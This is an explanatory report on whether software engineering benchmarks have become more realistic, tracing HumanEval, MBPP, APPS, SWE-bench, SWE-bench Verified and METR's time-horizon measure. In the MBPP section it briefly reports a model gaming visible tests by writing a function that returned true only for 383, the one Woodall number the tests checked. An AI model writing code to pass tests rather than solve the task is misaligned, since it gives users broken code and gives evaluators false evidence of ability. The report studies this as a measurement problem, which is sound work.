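# Have software engineering benchmarks become more realistic, and what does realism change in the measurement of AI?

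## What makes a coding task realistic or contrived

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each task includes a way to score the answer, nearly always by running it, and the main result is the share of tasks a system gets right. The benchmarks of 2021 posed short puzzles that asked for a single function. Later ones took their tasks from real software projects; the best known, SWE-bench, uses problem reports from public Python projects. AI companies quote the scores when they release a model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, also converts results on software tasks into a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can complete.

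Anything artificial in the tasks affects all of these figures. Critics call the tasks contrived, and benchmark makers respond with new ones they describe as more realistic. But "realistic" covers several properties, and a benchmark can gain one while losing another.

### The parts of a task

A coding task has a request, an environment, a grader and limits. The request is the text the system receives. In tasks from real projects, it is usually an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. The environment is the computer set-up where the system works, typically a copy of the project's repository (its stored code and history) from just before somebody dealt with the issue. The limits cap the time, steps or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

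A coding task is given to an agent, which is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a command line and an editor to read files, change code and run programs until it stops. A surrounding program, the scaffold, passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine scaffolds that all ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a benchmark of command-line work called Terminal-Bench, with success rates from 58.0% to 79.8%. A score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together, even where a leaderboard lists it under the model alone.

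Most graders are hidden tests, which are automatic checks that the agent does not see. SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull request that originally fixed the issue. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review and may merge. Some of the tests fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's change. Others pass on the old code and must still pass after the change, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which every test passes.

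A grader can also be a second language model with a list of criteria, or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares these options with tests. Tests are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. Model graders can handle open-ended work, but their verdicts vary between runs and need checking against human ones. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

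### Seven ways to be realistic

People usually judge a coding task's realism by whether it comes from a project's history or was invented for the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, including coding benchmarks, and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used constructed tasks at least in part. One advantage of an invented task is that, while it is new, its answer cannot be in any model's training data.

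Coding tasks also differ in the size of the codebase. In a repository with thousands of files, much of the work is finding the right place to make a change. Context is a separate factor, meaning what a worker already knows before starting. On the same large project, a maintainer has much more context than a new contractor. METR describes low-context tasks as isolated ones that need no prior knowledge of a codebase, and lists them as one way its own tests differ from real work.

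Another property is the specification, which is what the task text says about the wanted result. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any answer, and that the text should make clear everything the grader checks. This is good advice for a test, but specifications at work are often less clear. In the same guide, Anthropic notes that two engineers can read one specification and interpret edge cases differently. At work they would ask someone, so a fifth property is whether the agent can ask questions. The sixth is what counts as done, which could be passing tests, satisfying a reviewer, or still working after a month of use.

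Even when every task in a benchmark is real, the way the tasks were selected can make the set as a whole unrealistic. Gorinova and colleagues point out that every SWE-bench task has a clearly filed issue and a cleanly merged fix, which much real work lacks. METR says that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two. This keeps the test useful for longer, but the tasks are not a sample of what developers do in an average week. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses convenient numbers. Success on it would not predict success with larger numbers.

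A task can have some of these properties without the others. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) has three realistic features: it derives its tasks from real open-source projects, words them vaguely and lets the agent ask questions. But the agent builds the project without seeing any of the original code, whereas much professional programming consists of changing existing code.

### One change to a billing program, posed four ways

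For example, somebody might want to change how an invoicing program rounds tax. The program rounds the tax on each line to a whole cent and then adds up the results, and they want it to round only once, at the end. On an invoice with ten lines, each for a $1.05 item taxed at 10%, the tax on each line is 10.5 cents. The program rounds that up to 11 cents, so the customer pays $1.10 in tax instead of $1.05.

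As a function puzzle, the request is to write a function that takes a list of prices in cents and a tax percentage, and returns the tax on their sum, with halves rounded up. The grader calls the function on a few dozen lists and compares the outputs with the expected numbers. It finishes in under a second and gives the same result every time. But most of the developer's work has already been done, because someone has noticed the fault, traced it to the rounding and decided on the rule.

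In the cleaned-up issue, the agent receives the whole repository and a tidy report, which gives the ten-item invoice as steps to reproduce the problem, the expected $1.05 and the actual $1.10. The agent now has to find the faulty code, and it may discover that the printed invoice and the company's accounts calculate tax in separate places. Scoring is also harder, because someone must rebuild the program as it stood at the time, with the old versions of its libraries, so that it behaves identically on every machine.

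The hidden tests also come from one developer's fix. Suppose that developer wrote a new function called `tax_on_total` and the tests call it by name. An agent that correctly repairs the existing function instead will fail the task because `tax_on_total` doesn't exist in its code. Gorinova and colleagues object to such grading in general because the tests depend on which functions exist and how other code calls them, so they are fair only if the request leaves the agent no real choice about either. Anthropic reports a simpler case from an audit of Terminal-Bench, where a request for a script could omit the file's location even though the tests required a particular one.

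A colleague would more likely type "tax is off by a few cents on big invoices, can you fix it?" The code and the right fix are the same, and only the wording has changed. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that holds each task and its reference fix constant while varying the information and style of the request. All seven models tested solved fewer tasks when the request resembled what users write.

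The short request is ambiguous in a way the tidy issue was not. The accountants may have chosen line-by-line rounding on purpose, in which case the mistake is in the printed total. In an office, a developer could ask a colleague. An agent with nobody to ask has to guess, and because the tests accept only one reading, it can fail even though its programming may be fine. One remedy is to simulate the colleague. In *ICAE-Bench*, the agent may ask a second language model up to 16 questions, and that model answers from a record of hidden requirements instead of making up answers. This keeps the answers consistent with the tests, but real colleagues misremember, change the plan halfway and sometimes object to the whole idea.

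In the fourth version, the agent opens a pull request and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. The maintainer may object that the agent ignored the program's standard way of handling money, or that reprinting last month's invoices would now give different totals. Hidden tests catch these faults only if someone wrote tests for them. Gorinova and colleagues note that an agent can pass every test while degrading the codebase in ways that a reviewer would immediately reject.

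Review is the closest of the four to the standard that professionals work to, but it is the hardest to turn into a number because maintainers disagree and have little time. Better evidence comes later, from whether anyone had to undo the change or customers complained. Gorinova and colleagues place these signals closest to the truth, but the signals take days or weeks to arrive, and it is often unclear which change caused them.

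### What automatic grading removes

Automatic grading needs a fixed definition of correctness, repeatable runs, and many tasks at a tolerable cost. Each of these requirements excludes some part of real software work from the tasks.

A fixed definition of correctness removes the part of the job in which people work out what they want. It also narrows the kinds of software that appear. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, describe a system that generates practice projects for agents. To keep the results testable, they require text-only programs, exact input and output formats, and clear success criteria. They also leave out documentation and deployment to concentrate on core functions. Their projects are for training, but a benchmark maker who relies on automatic tests faces the same pressure to choose software that is easy to test.

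Repeatability matters because an agent's results vary between attempts. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, so evaluators run each task more than once. They can repeat a task under the same conditions with a frozen copy of a repository, but not with a live payment service or a team that is changing the same code.

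METR's original suite had around 170 tasks in total, but METR estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. With that many tasks, every hour of expert attention per task becomes a serious expense, so benchmark makers trade realism against variety, construction cost and running cost.

METR also points to a problem with tasks that a program can grade. Models are likely to be unusually good at them, because any such task can double as a training exercise and AI companies train their models heavily on such exercises. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, a benchmark maker has to build something more realistic than the companies' own training material, which is hard for a small organisation.

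### Validity and difficulty

A misleading benchmark score may lack construct validity or external validity, two terms from the social sciences. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) defines external validity as how well a result generalises beyond the conditions of the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) identifies "narrow proxies that are easy to score" as a typical threat to construct validity, and short artificial tasks that do not reflect real work as a typical threat to external validity.

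The billing puzzle has good construct validity as a test of whether a model can write a short function from an exact description, but very little as a test of software engineering. External validity concerns, for example, whether an agent that fixes tidy issues in popular Python projects would do as well on a bank's private code.

Current benchmarks tend to make broad claims about what coding agents can do. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmarks that appear in the reports for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. One had too little documentation to analyse on this point. Of the other eight, only two stated explicitly what they measure, and seven used a pass rate, two of them alongside a quality score. Passing tests is evidence that an agent can implement something, but they argue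 that it does not establish that the agent can understand requirements, design a system, or review or maintain code. They do not call any of the benchmarks invalid, and they did not systematically audit how the makers had validated them.

Realism is separate from difficulty, so making a benchmark harder does not make it more realistic. A programming contest puzzle can defeat most professionals and still resemble nothing they do at work, while correcting a misspelt label in a large application is real work but trivial. A low score also does not prove that the tasks demand much skill. Anthropic warns that a task the strongest models never pass in many attempts is usually broken. Vague wording makes a task both harder and more realistic, but a failure may then reflect either the agent's poor judgement or a test that enforces an unstated preference.

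### How developers spend their time

Even a perfect benchmark of code changes would cover only part of a developer's job. *Today was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues, 2019) analysed 5,971 survey responses from Microsoft developers and confirmed earlier findings that developers "actually spend little time on development". *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Russo, Hanel and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the 2019 paper's breakdown of a typical day. Coding took 17% of the day (15% in the 2021 paper's text), meetings 15%, bug fixing 14%, email 10%, testing 8%, code review 5% and specification 3%. Thomas Zimmermann, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that year that developers spent 96 minutes writing code on a good day and 66 on a bad one.

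Coding, bug fixing and testing add up to 39% of that day, which is a generous estimate of what repository benchmarks cover. Some of the remaining time is also useful work. Meyer and colleagues found that developers resented meetings and interruptions while they were building something, but considered them constructive during planning, specification and release, when a team works out what the billing program should do. When a benchmark starts with a complete issue, the agent doesn't have to do that work.

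Later surveys found similar results. Russo and colleagues surveyed 192 engineers from many companies who were working from home in April 2020, and the engineers reported spending 18% of their time coding. In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 using a finer list of sixteen activities. The developers reported spending about 12% of their time on communication and meetings, 11% on coding and 9% on debugging. All of these figures are self-reported, and only about 8% of the developers invited to take the *Time Warp* survey completed it. The figures also predate the coding agents that came into use in 2025, so developers may divide their time differently now.

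## 2021 to 2024: from short functions to real GitHub issues

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI, Google and several American universities released HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, three sets of programming problems for language models. They covered only the coding part of a developer's work, and only at the scale of a function or short program written from scratch.

Their main advance was in grading. Researchers had often graded generated code by how much its text overlapped with a reference answer, which penalises a correct program that uses different names or steps. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that wrong programs often overlapped more with the reference than right ones did. All three benchmarks instead use unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check its outputs.

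### Three sets of puzzles

Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 HumanEval problems by hand to test Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. They didn't reuse published puzzles because GitHub already contained solutions to many of them. In each problem, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a short description, usually with examples, and writes the rest. One problem is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in even positions. One line of code is enough, but Codex had only a 17% chance of solving the problem in a single attempt. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and an answer must pass all of them.

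Google introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) a month later. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write 974 problems, each with a short description, a solution and three tests. Each description had to be concrete enough for a person to write the program without asking for clarification. The median solution is five lines long.

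The prompt for each MBPP problem included all three of its tests, so the model could write code to fit them. One problem required a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a particular sequence of integers. The model wrote a function that returned "true" for 383, the only Woodall number in the tests, and "false" for everything else. Austin and colleagues found such solutions were rare.

APPS was the largest and hardest of the three. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) collected 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, and kept half for testing. The easiest are tasks like counting the vowels in a string, and the hardest are at the level of international student competitions. The descriptions average 293 words, and the problems kept for testing have an average of 21.2 test cases each.

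The first scores were low. The best model in the APPS paper solved about 1% of the problems. On HumanEval, GPT-3 solved none and Codex solved 28.8%. Google's largest model solved 59.6% of MBPP problems in at least one of 80 attempts, but only about one attempt in six passed.

### Counting several attempts

Because the number of attempts matters so much, Chen and colleagues reported a figure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. The simplest way to measure it would be to make k attempts at each problem and see whether any succeeds, but the result would depend heavily on luck. They instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

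pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all fail, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts all fail. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a problem and 5 are correct. The chance of picking a failure is 15/20, so pass@1 is 25%. Of the 15,504 ways to choose five attempts, 3,003 (19.4%) contain only failures, so pass@5 is about 81%. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)^5, which gives 76%, is biased. They used 200 attempts per problem.

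A high pass@k is less useful when nobody can tell which attempt is correct. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the tests to select a correct one. When Chen and colleagues instead selected the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. People who ask for new code usually have no finished tests for it, so pass@1 is closer to ordinary use.

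### Weak tests, vague puzzles and saturation

The grading had problems even on puzzles this small. One MBPP task was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every passing solution from Google's best model removed all occurrences, and these passed because no test used a string with more than two occurrences. Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model solved 33 under the old tests and 29 under the new ones, so about 12% of its apparent successes were wrong.

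APPS had a similar weakness in problems with only two tests, especially where the answer was "yes" or "no". Hendrycks and colleagues checked a model's passing solutions to 12 such problems and found that 8 were wrong. They considered this minor because it affected under 1% of the two-test problems, but that percentage includes all the problems the model failed, which cannot be false positives. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) described the APPS false positive rate as high. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) found the same problem in HumanEval, where additional tests reduced pass@1 by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%.

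Some puzzles were also ambiguous, despite the instructions to the crowdworkers. One MBPP description read, in full, "Write a python function to count the number of squares in a rectangle." Austin and colleagues corrected a subset of the problems by hand, adding missing details and repairing tests. On 100 problems that existed in both versions, their largest model solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the corrected ones. They also tried having a person give the model short hints in plain language to correct its first answer. Four turns of hints raised the success rate from 30% to 65%. Conversation is closer to how people work, but clean descriptions are much easier to use in a benchmark because they don't require a person to give hints.

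By June 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 92% on HumanEval, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model puts the firm on a collision course with OpenAI and Google*. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it can barely distinguish between models. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), all six models tested solved the same 113 of the 164 HumanEval problems, leaving only 51 that could distinguish between them. All six also solved the same 318 of the 378 problems in a commonly used part of MBPP.

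Saturation did not show that models could do a programmer's job, because the puzzles have no existing code to read, no old behaviour to preserve and no answer to maintain afterwards. Chen and colleagues had already seen that success on short requests did not carry over to longer ones. They chained simple steps, such as changing text to lower case and removing every third character, into artificial tasks. Each added step cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of about two to three, although a programmer who can manage two such steps can usually manage ten.

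### How SWE-bench turned old fixes into tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, found a way to get larger tasks without inventing them. When somebody fixes a bug in a public project, the project's history often contains the complaint, the code before the fix, the fix itself and new tests. That is nearly everything a benchmark task needs. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, collected these records in four steps:

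1. They downloaded 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Among them were Django, which developers use to build websites, and scikit-learn, a machine learning library.
2. They kept the pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. To find the issue, a program searched the pull request for phrases such as "fixes #24". This left 11,407 candidates.
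3. They split each pull request in two. The changes to the tests became the hidden tests, and the other changes became the reference fix, or "gold patch". The text of the issue became the request, and the repository went back to its state before the fix.
4. They installed the old version of the project and ran the tests before and after applying the reference fix. A task stayed only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks that would not install or run.

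This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty of the original pull requests. The fail-to-pass rule gives evidence that the tests detect the change, because the old code fails them and the real fix passes them. Each task also has tests for existing features; the median is 51 per task.

Jimenez and colleagues anticipated the problem in the billing example, where the tests call a new function whose name the agent could not know. They removed tasks whose test records contained the errors that such missing names typically produce. This filter can catch missing names, but not tests that check other details the issue never mentions.

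In the first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17%. Each model was given some files from the repository, selected by keyword search, and had to write its changes in a single answer. The models were not yet working as agents, so they could not open other files or run anything.

Part of the failure came from the set-up. In almost half of the tasks, the search missed every file that the real fix had changed, with room for 27,000 tokens of code. When Claude 2 received exactly the files that the fix had changed, its score rose to 4.8%. Its score was still only 5.9% when it saw just the lines around the fix, with the rest of each file collapsed.

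Agents soon did much better. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports a top score of 20% on SWE-bench in early August 2024. It also reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 more self-contained tasks, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. Part of the progress therefore came from better scaffolds.

### What became real and what stayed artificial

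SWE-bench uses real codebases that average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. The bugs and feature requests are also real, and maintainers accepted the reference fixes. Models now have to find the code that needs changing, which in the reference fixes is, on average, 33 lines across 1.7 files.

An agent submits one change, the tests run, and the task is over. A human contributor would often get comments from a maintainer and revise the work. The agent also can't ask the person who reported the problem any questions.

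OpenAI describes a task from scikit-learn that shows how this can make a correct answer nearly impossible. A user reported that a function accepted an option called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. A developer could make the option work or remove it. The project decided to phase it out, and contributors to the pull request agreed on the wording of a warning to users. The hidden test requires that exact warning, but the issue contains neither the decision nor the wording, so an agent could write a sensible fix and still fail.

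Tests can also be too lenient. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, not the project's whole test suite. Wang and colleagues, cited by Gorinova and colleagues, found that 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed other tests by the projects' developers, and 29.6% behaved differently from the reference fix. Different behaviour is not always a mistake, because an issue may have several good solutions. Jimenez and colleagues themselves warned that generated code could pass the tests and still be less complete, efficient or readable than human code. In a later study, maintainers would not have merged many of the passing patches.

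Researchers disagree about issues that already suggest a fix. Aleithan and colleagues treat this as a leak of the solution and put its rate at about 33%. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, object that real bug reports often include suggested fixes and that many projects ask for them. Such issues are realistic, but they make some of the score depend on a diagnosis that the user has already made.

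### SWE-bench Verified: cleaning the tasks by hand

OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge whether its models were becoming able to act autonomously in potentially dangerous ways. Impossible tasks could make a model look safer than it was, so OpenAI worked with the makers of SWE-bench to have people check the tasks. In August 2024, it released the 500 that remained as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that its own engineers had labelled. Three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. They rated how clear the issue was and whether the tests might reject valid solutions on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant a serious problem. They could also report other faults, and they estimated how long a developer would need for the fix.

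OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a single reviewer could remove a task. It flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that could unfairly reject a correct answer. Many tasks had both problems, and 68.3% failed the review in total. From the roughly 540 that passed, OpenAI took as many as it could that needed more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

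These percentages probably overstate how many tasks were unusable. If three reviewers each independently objected to 10% of good tasks by mistake, together they would remove about 27% of the good tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter was likely too strict, but it preferred to lose some good tasks to be more confident in the rest.

The review had a large effect on scores. With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, its GPT-4o model solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. Verified contains a larger share of quick fixes, so OpenAI also compared tasks estimated to take a similar amount of time. Average scores rose within these groups too, most clearly among the shorter tasks, so the larger share of quick fixes does not fully explain the increase.

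This is good evidence that flaws in the original benchmark caused many failures, but it doesn't show that all the removed tasks were impossible. The reviewers estimated how long each fix would take assuming the task had no problems, so their estimates left out the time a developer would spend working out a vague request. A vague task could therefore end up in the same time group as a clear one even if it needed more judgement. Removing it would raise the group's score whether it was impossible or only harder to interpret.

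OpenAI made the scores more trustworthy partly by removing unclear tasks. Reports like the scikit-learn one make poor test questions, but they are normal in software work. A failure on Verified is more likely to be the agent's own mistake, but a success is weaker evidence that the agent can handle an unclear request. Kim and colleagues later found that the task descriptions in Verified are much more detailed and formal than what developers type to coding agents.

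The new release also made grading easier to repeat by running each task in a container, a packaged copy of the software environment. Differences between computers had sometimes caused correct solutions to fail. Containers did not remove this problem entirely. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports its own runs of the benchmark, covers only the 484 of 500 tasks that the organisation could validate on its infrastructure.

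### What the 500 tasks contain

AI companies widely adopted Verified as a measure of coding ability, but Brand and Denain found in a June 2025 analysis that nearly half its tasks come from Django. The five projects with the most tasks supply over 80% of the total, and the five with the fewest supply about 8%. A model that knows Django well therefore has a considerable advantage.

Most of the fixes are also small. Brand and Denain combined the reviewers' time estimates with the average number of lines that the reference fixes changed:

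| Estimated time for a developer | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

The times are estimates for an experienced engineer who already knows the codebase, and may be too short for anyone else. When METR had engineers fix four of the tasks in the shortest group, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole table, and Brand and Denain note that METR did not specify how well its engineers knew the projects.

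Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The selection rules partly explain this mix, because a merged pull request that resolves an issue and comes with tests is often a small, isolated repair, and the human review then removed tasks without a clear scope. Brand and Denain conclude that a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by itself, but not that it can do software engineering in general.

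The tasks were also ageing. Half date from 2020 or earlier, and all come from public projects that AI companies are likely to use as training data. Jimenez and colleagues had designed their method so that researchers could keep adding new issues, and in 2023 they found that most models scored about the same on older and newer issues. But Verified is a fixed set, and Brand and Denain judged its risk of contamination high.

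They were more positive about the quality of the tasks. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid because the description was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. If the same proportion holds for the rest of the 85, about 6% of the benchmark is faulty. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two submissions had solved, the figure is 10%. They settled on a range of 5% to 10%.

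That estimate assumes that a task is sound if most leading systems can solve it, but a model may pass a faulty test because it remembers the original fix from its training data. The estimate also turned out to be too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had often failed. At least about 16% of the whole benchmark is therefore faulty.

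## March 2025: measuring AI by how long tasks take people

A resolve rate is hard to interpret outside its own benchmark. Scores of 90% on HumanEval and 20% on SWE-bench don't show how much more one model can do than another, and each benchmark goes from too hard to saturated within a few years. In March 2025, METR proposed a measure that could cover every model since 2019. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and estimated each AI system's 50% time horizon, the task length, in human time, at which the system succeeds half the time.

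### Three sets of tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks, which take people between one second and 30 hours. These five give an idea of the range:

| Time for a person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
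| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing financial trades 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor |

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 of the tasks, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. They cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The designers wanted tasks that require economically useful skills and did not try to make them as hard as possible. Some, like the data conversion, could be a small freelance job. Others are closer to puzzles, such as constructing a crossword or guessing a hidden function with a penalty for each test.

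RE-Bench has seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. In one, the agent receives a language model whose internal table of words has been scrambled, and must restore as much of its performance as possible. In another, it must build a model that predicts text without using division or exponentiation. The work resembles real research engineering, but restrictions like the ban on division are artificial, and the goal of every problem is to improve a single number.

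The 66 SWAA tasks (Software Atomic Actions) each consist of one step and take people at most 30 seconds. One is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, with one of them named `credentials.txt`. Others involve completing a word of code, doing simple arithmetic or deciding which team should handle an alert. METR added them because GPT-3 had failed every longer task, which left no way to measure the oldest models. METR wrote the questions before running any model on them, to avoid favouring particular systems.

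SWAA is the most contrived of the three sets because it isolates moments of a developer's work from their context. In a later note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) concedes that SWAA is lower in quality than some existing easy benchmarks, but argues that this hardly matters for the long-run trend, which looks much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

All three sets also share some artificial features. A program does the scoring, no task involves other people or agents, the environment rarely changes by itself, and a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so unrealistic that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Kwa and colleagues share some of this concern and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same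 length.

### Timing the people

METR hired contractors from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and on HCAST they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a special web application, because the usual set-up adds several seconds or more, too much for a question that takes two seconds. METR used more than 800 timed attempts, or "baselines", totalling 2,529 hours.

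A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the two times multiplied together, so 30 minutes and two hours give one hour. The ordinary average would be 75 minutes. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted the models' results better. METR estimates that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher.

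METR set some task lengths without this calculation. It had no human baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so it used researchers' estimates. It counted every RE-Bench task as eight hours, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Only 286 of the 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and METR left the failures out of its time estimates. Many failures had causes that do not apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of specialist knowledge. The payment scheme also encouraged contractors to give up early on a task and move to one where they expected to earn more.

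Leaving out failed attempts can make a hard task look shorter than it is. If one person finishes in three hours and two others give up after six, the recorded length is three hours. Kwa and colleagues warn that this bias is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore contain only a few minutes of technical work.

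### From success rates to a time horizon

Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds at a task.
- t is the task's length in human time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
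- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

When a task is as long as the horizon, t equals h, so the expression in brackets is zero, and σ(0) is 50%. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's results. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so nine variations on one puzzle together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

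Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio between h and t matters. Doubling a task's length from 10 to 20 minutes reduces the odds of success by the same factor as doubling it from four hours to eight.

For example, OpenAI's o3 model has a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, so suppose that o3's is five times shorter, or 22 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, which the logistic function gives when x is ln 4, or 1.386. The slope must therefore satisfy

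β × ln(110 / 22) = 1.386

Since ln 5 is 1.609, β is about 0.86. For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes and ln(110/480) is −1.473. Multiplying by 0.86 gives about −1.27, and σ(−1.27) gives a predicted success rate of about 22%. The same curve predicts about 63% on a one-hour task and 89% on a ten-minute task, so success declines gradually as tasks get longer, without a sudden drop at 110 minutes.

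### The trend METR found

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, which METR added in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the horizon grew exponentially. It doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

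The interval comes from repeating the calculation 10,000 times with random selections of task families, tasks and attempts. The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon because errors in the horizons tend to be correlated across models. For example, if the suite's four-hour tasks are unusually easy, every model's measured horizon is longer, but the growth rate changes little.

The growth rate also affects forecasts more than the starting horizon does. Kwa and colleagues calculate when a model might reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's earlier o1 model. Halving the starting horizon would delay that date by about seven months, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

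Their central forecast was that AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029, but they noted that growth since 2024 might be faster than the long-run trend. METR reports in its note on the method's limitations that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. Doubling every 207 days would have increased them only about 2.5 times.

### Common misreadings

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are a person's working time, not the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. Joining short tasks together also doesn't create a long one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide the work between them. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where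 each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

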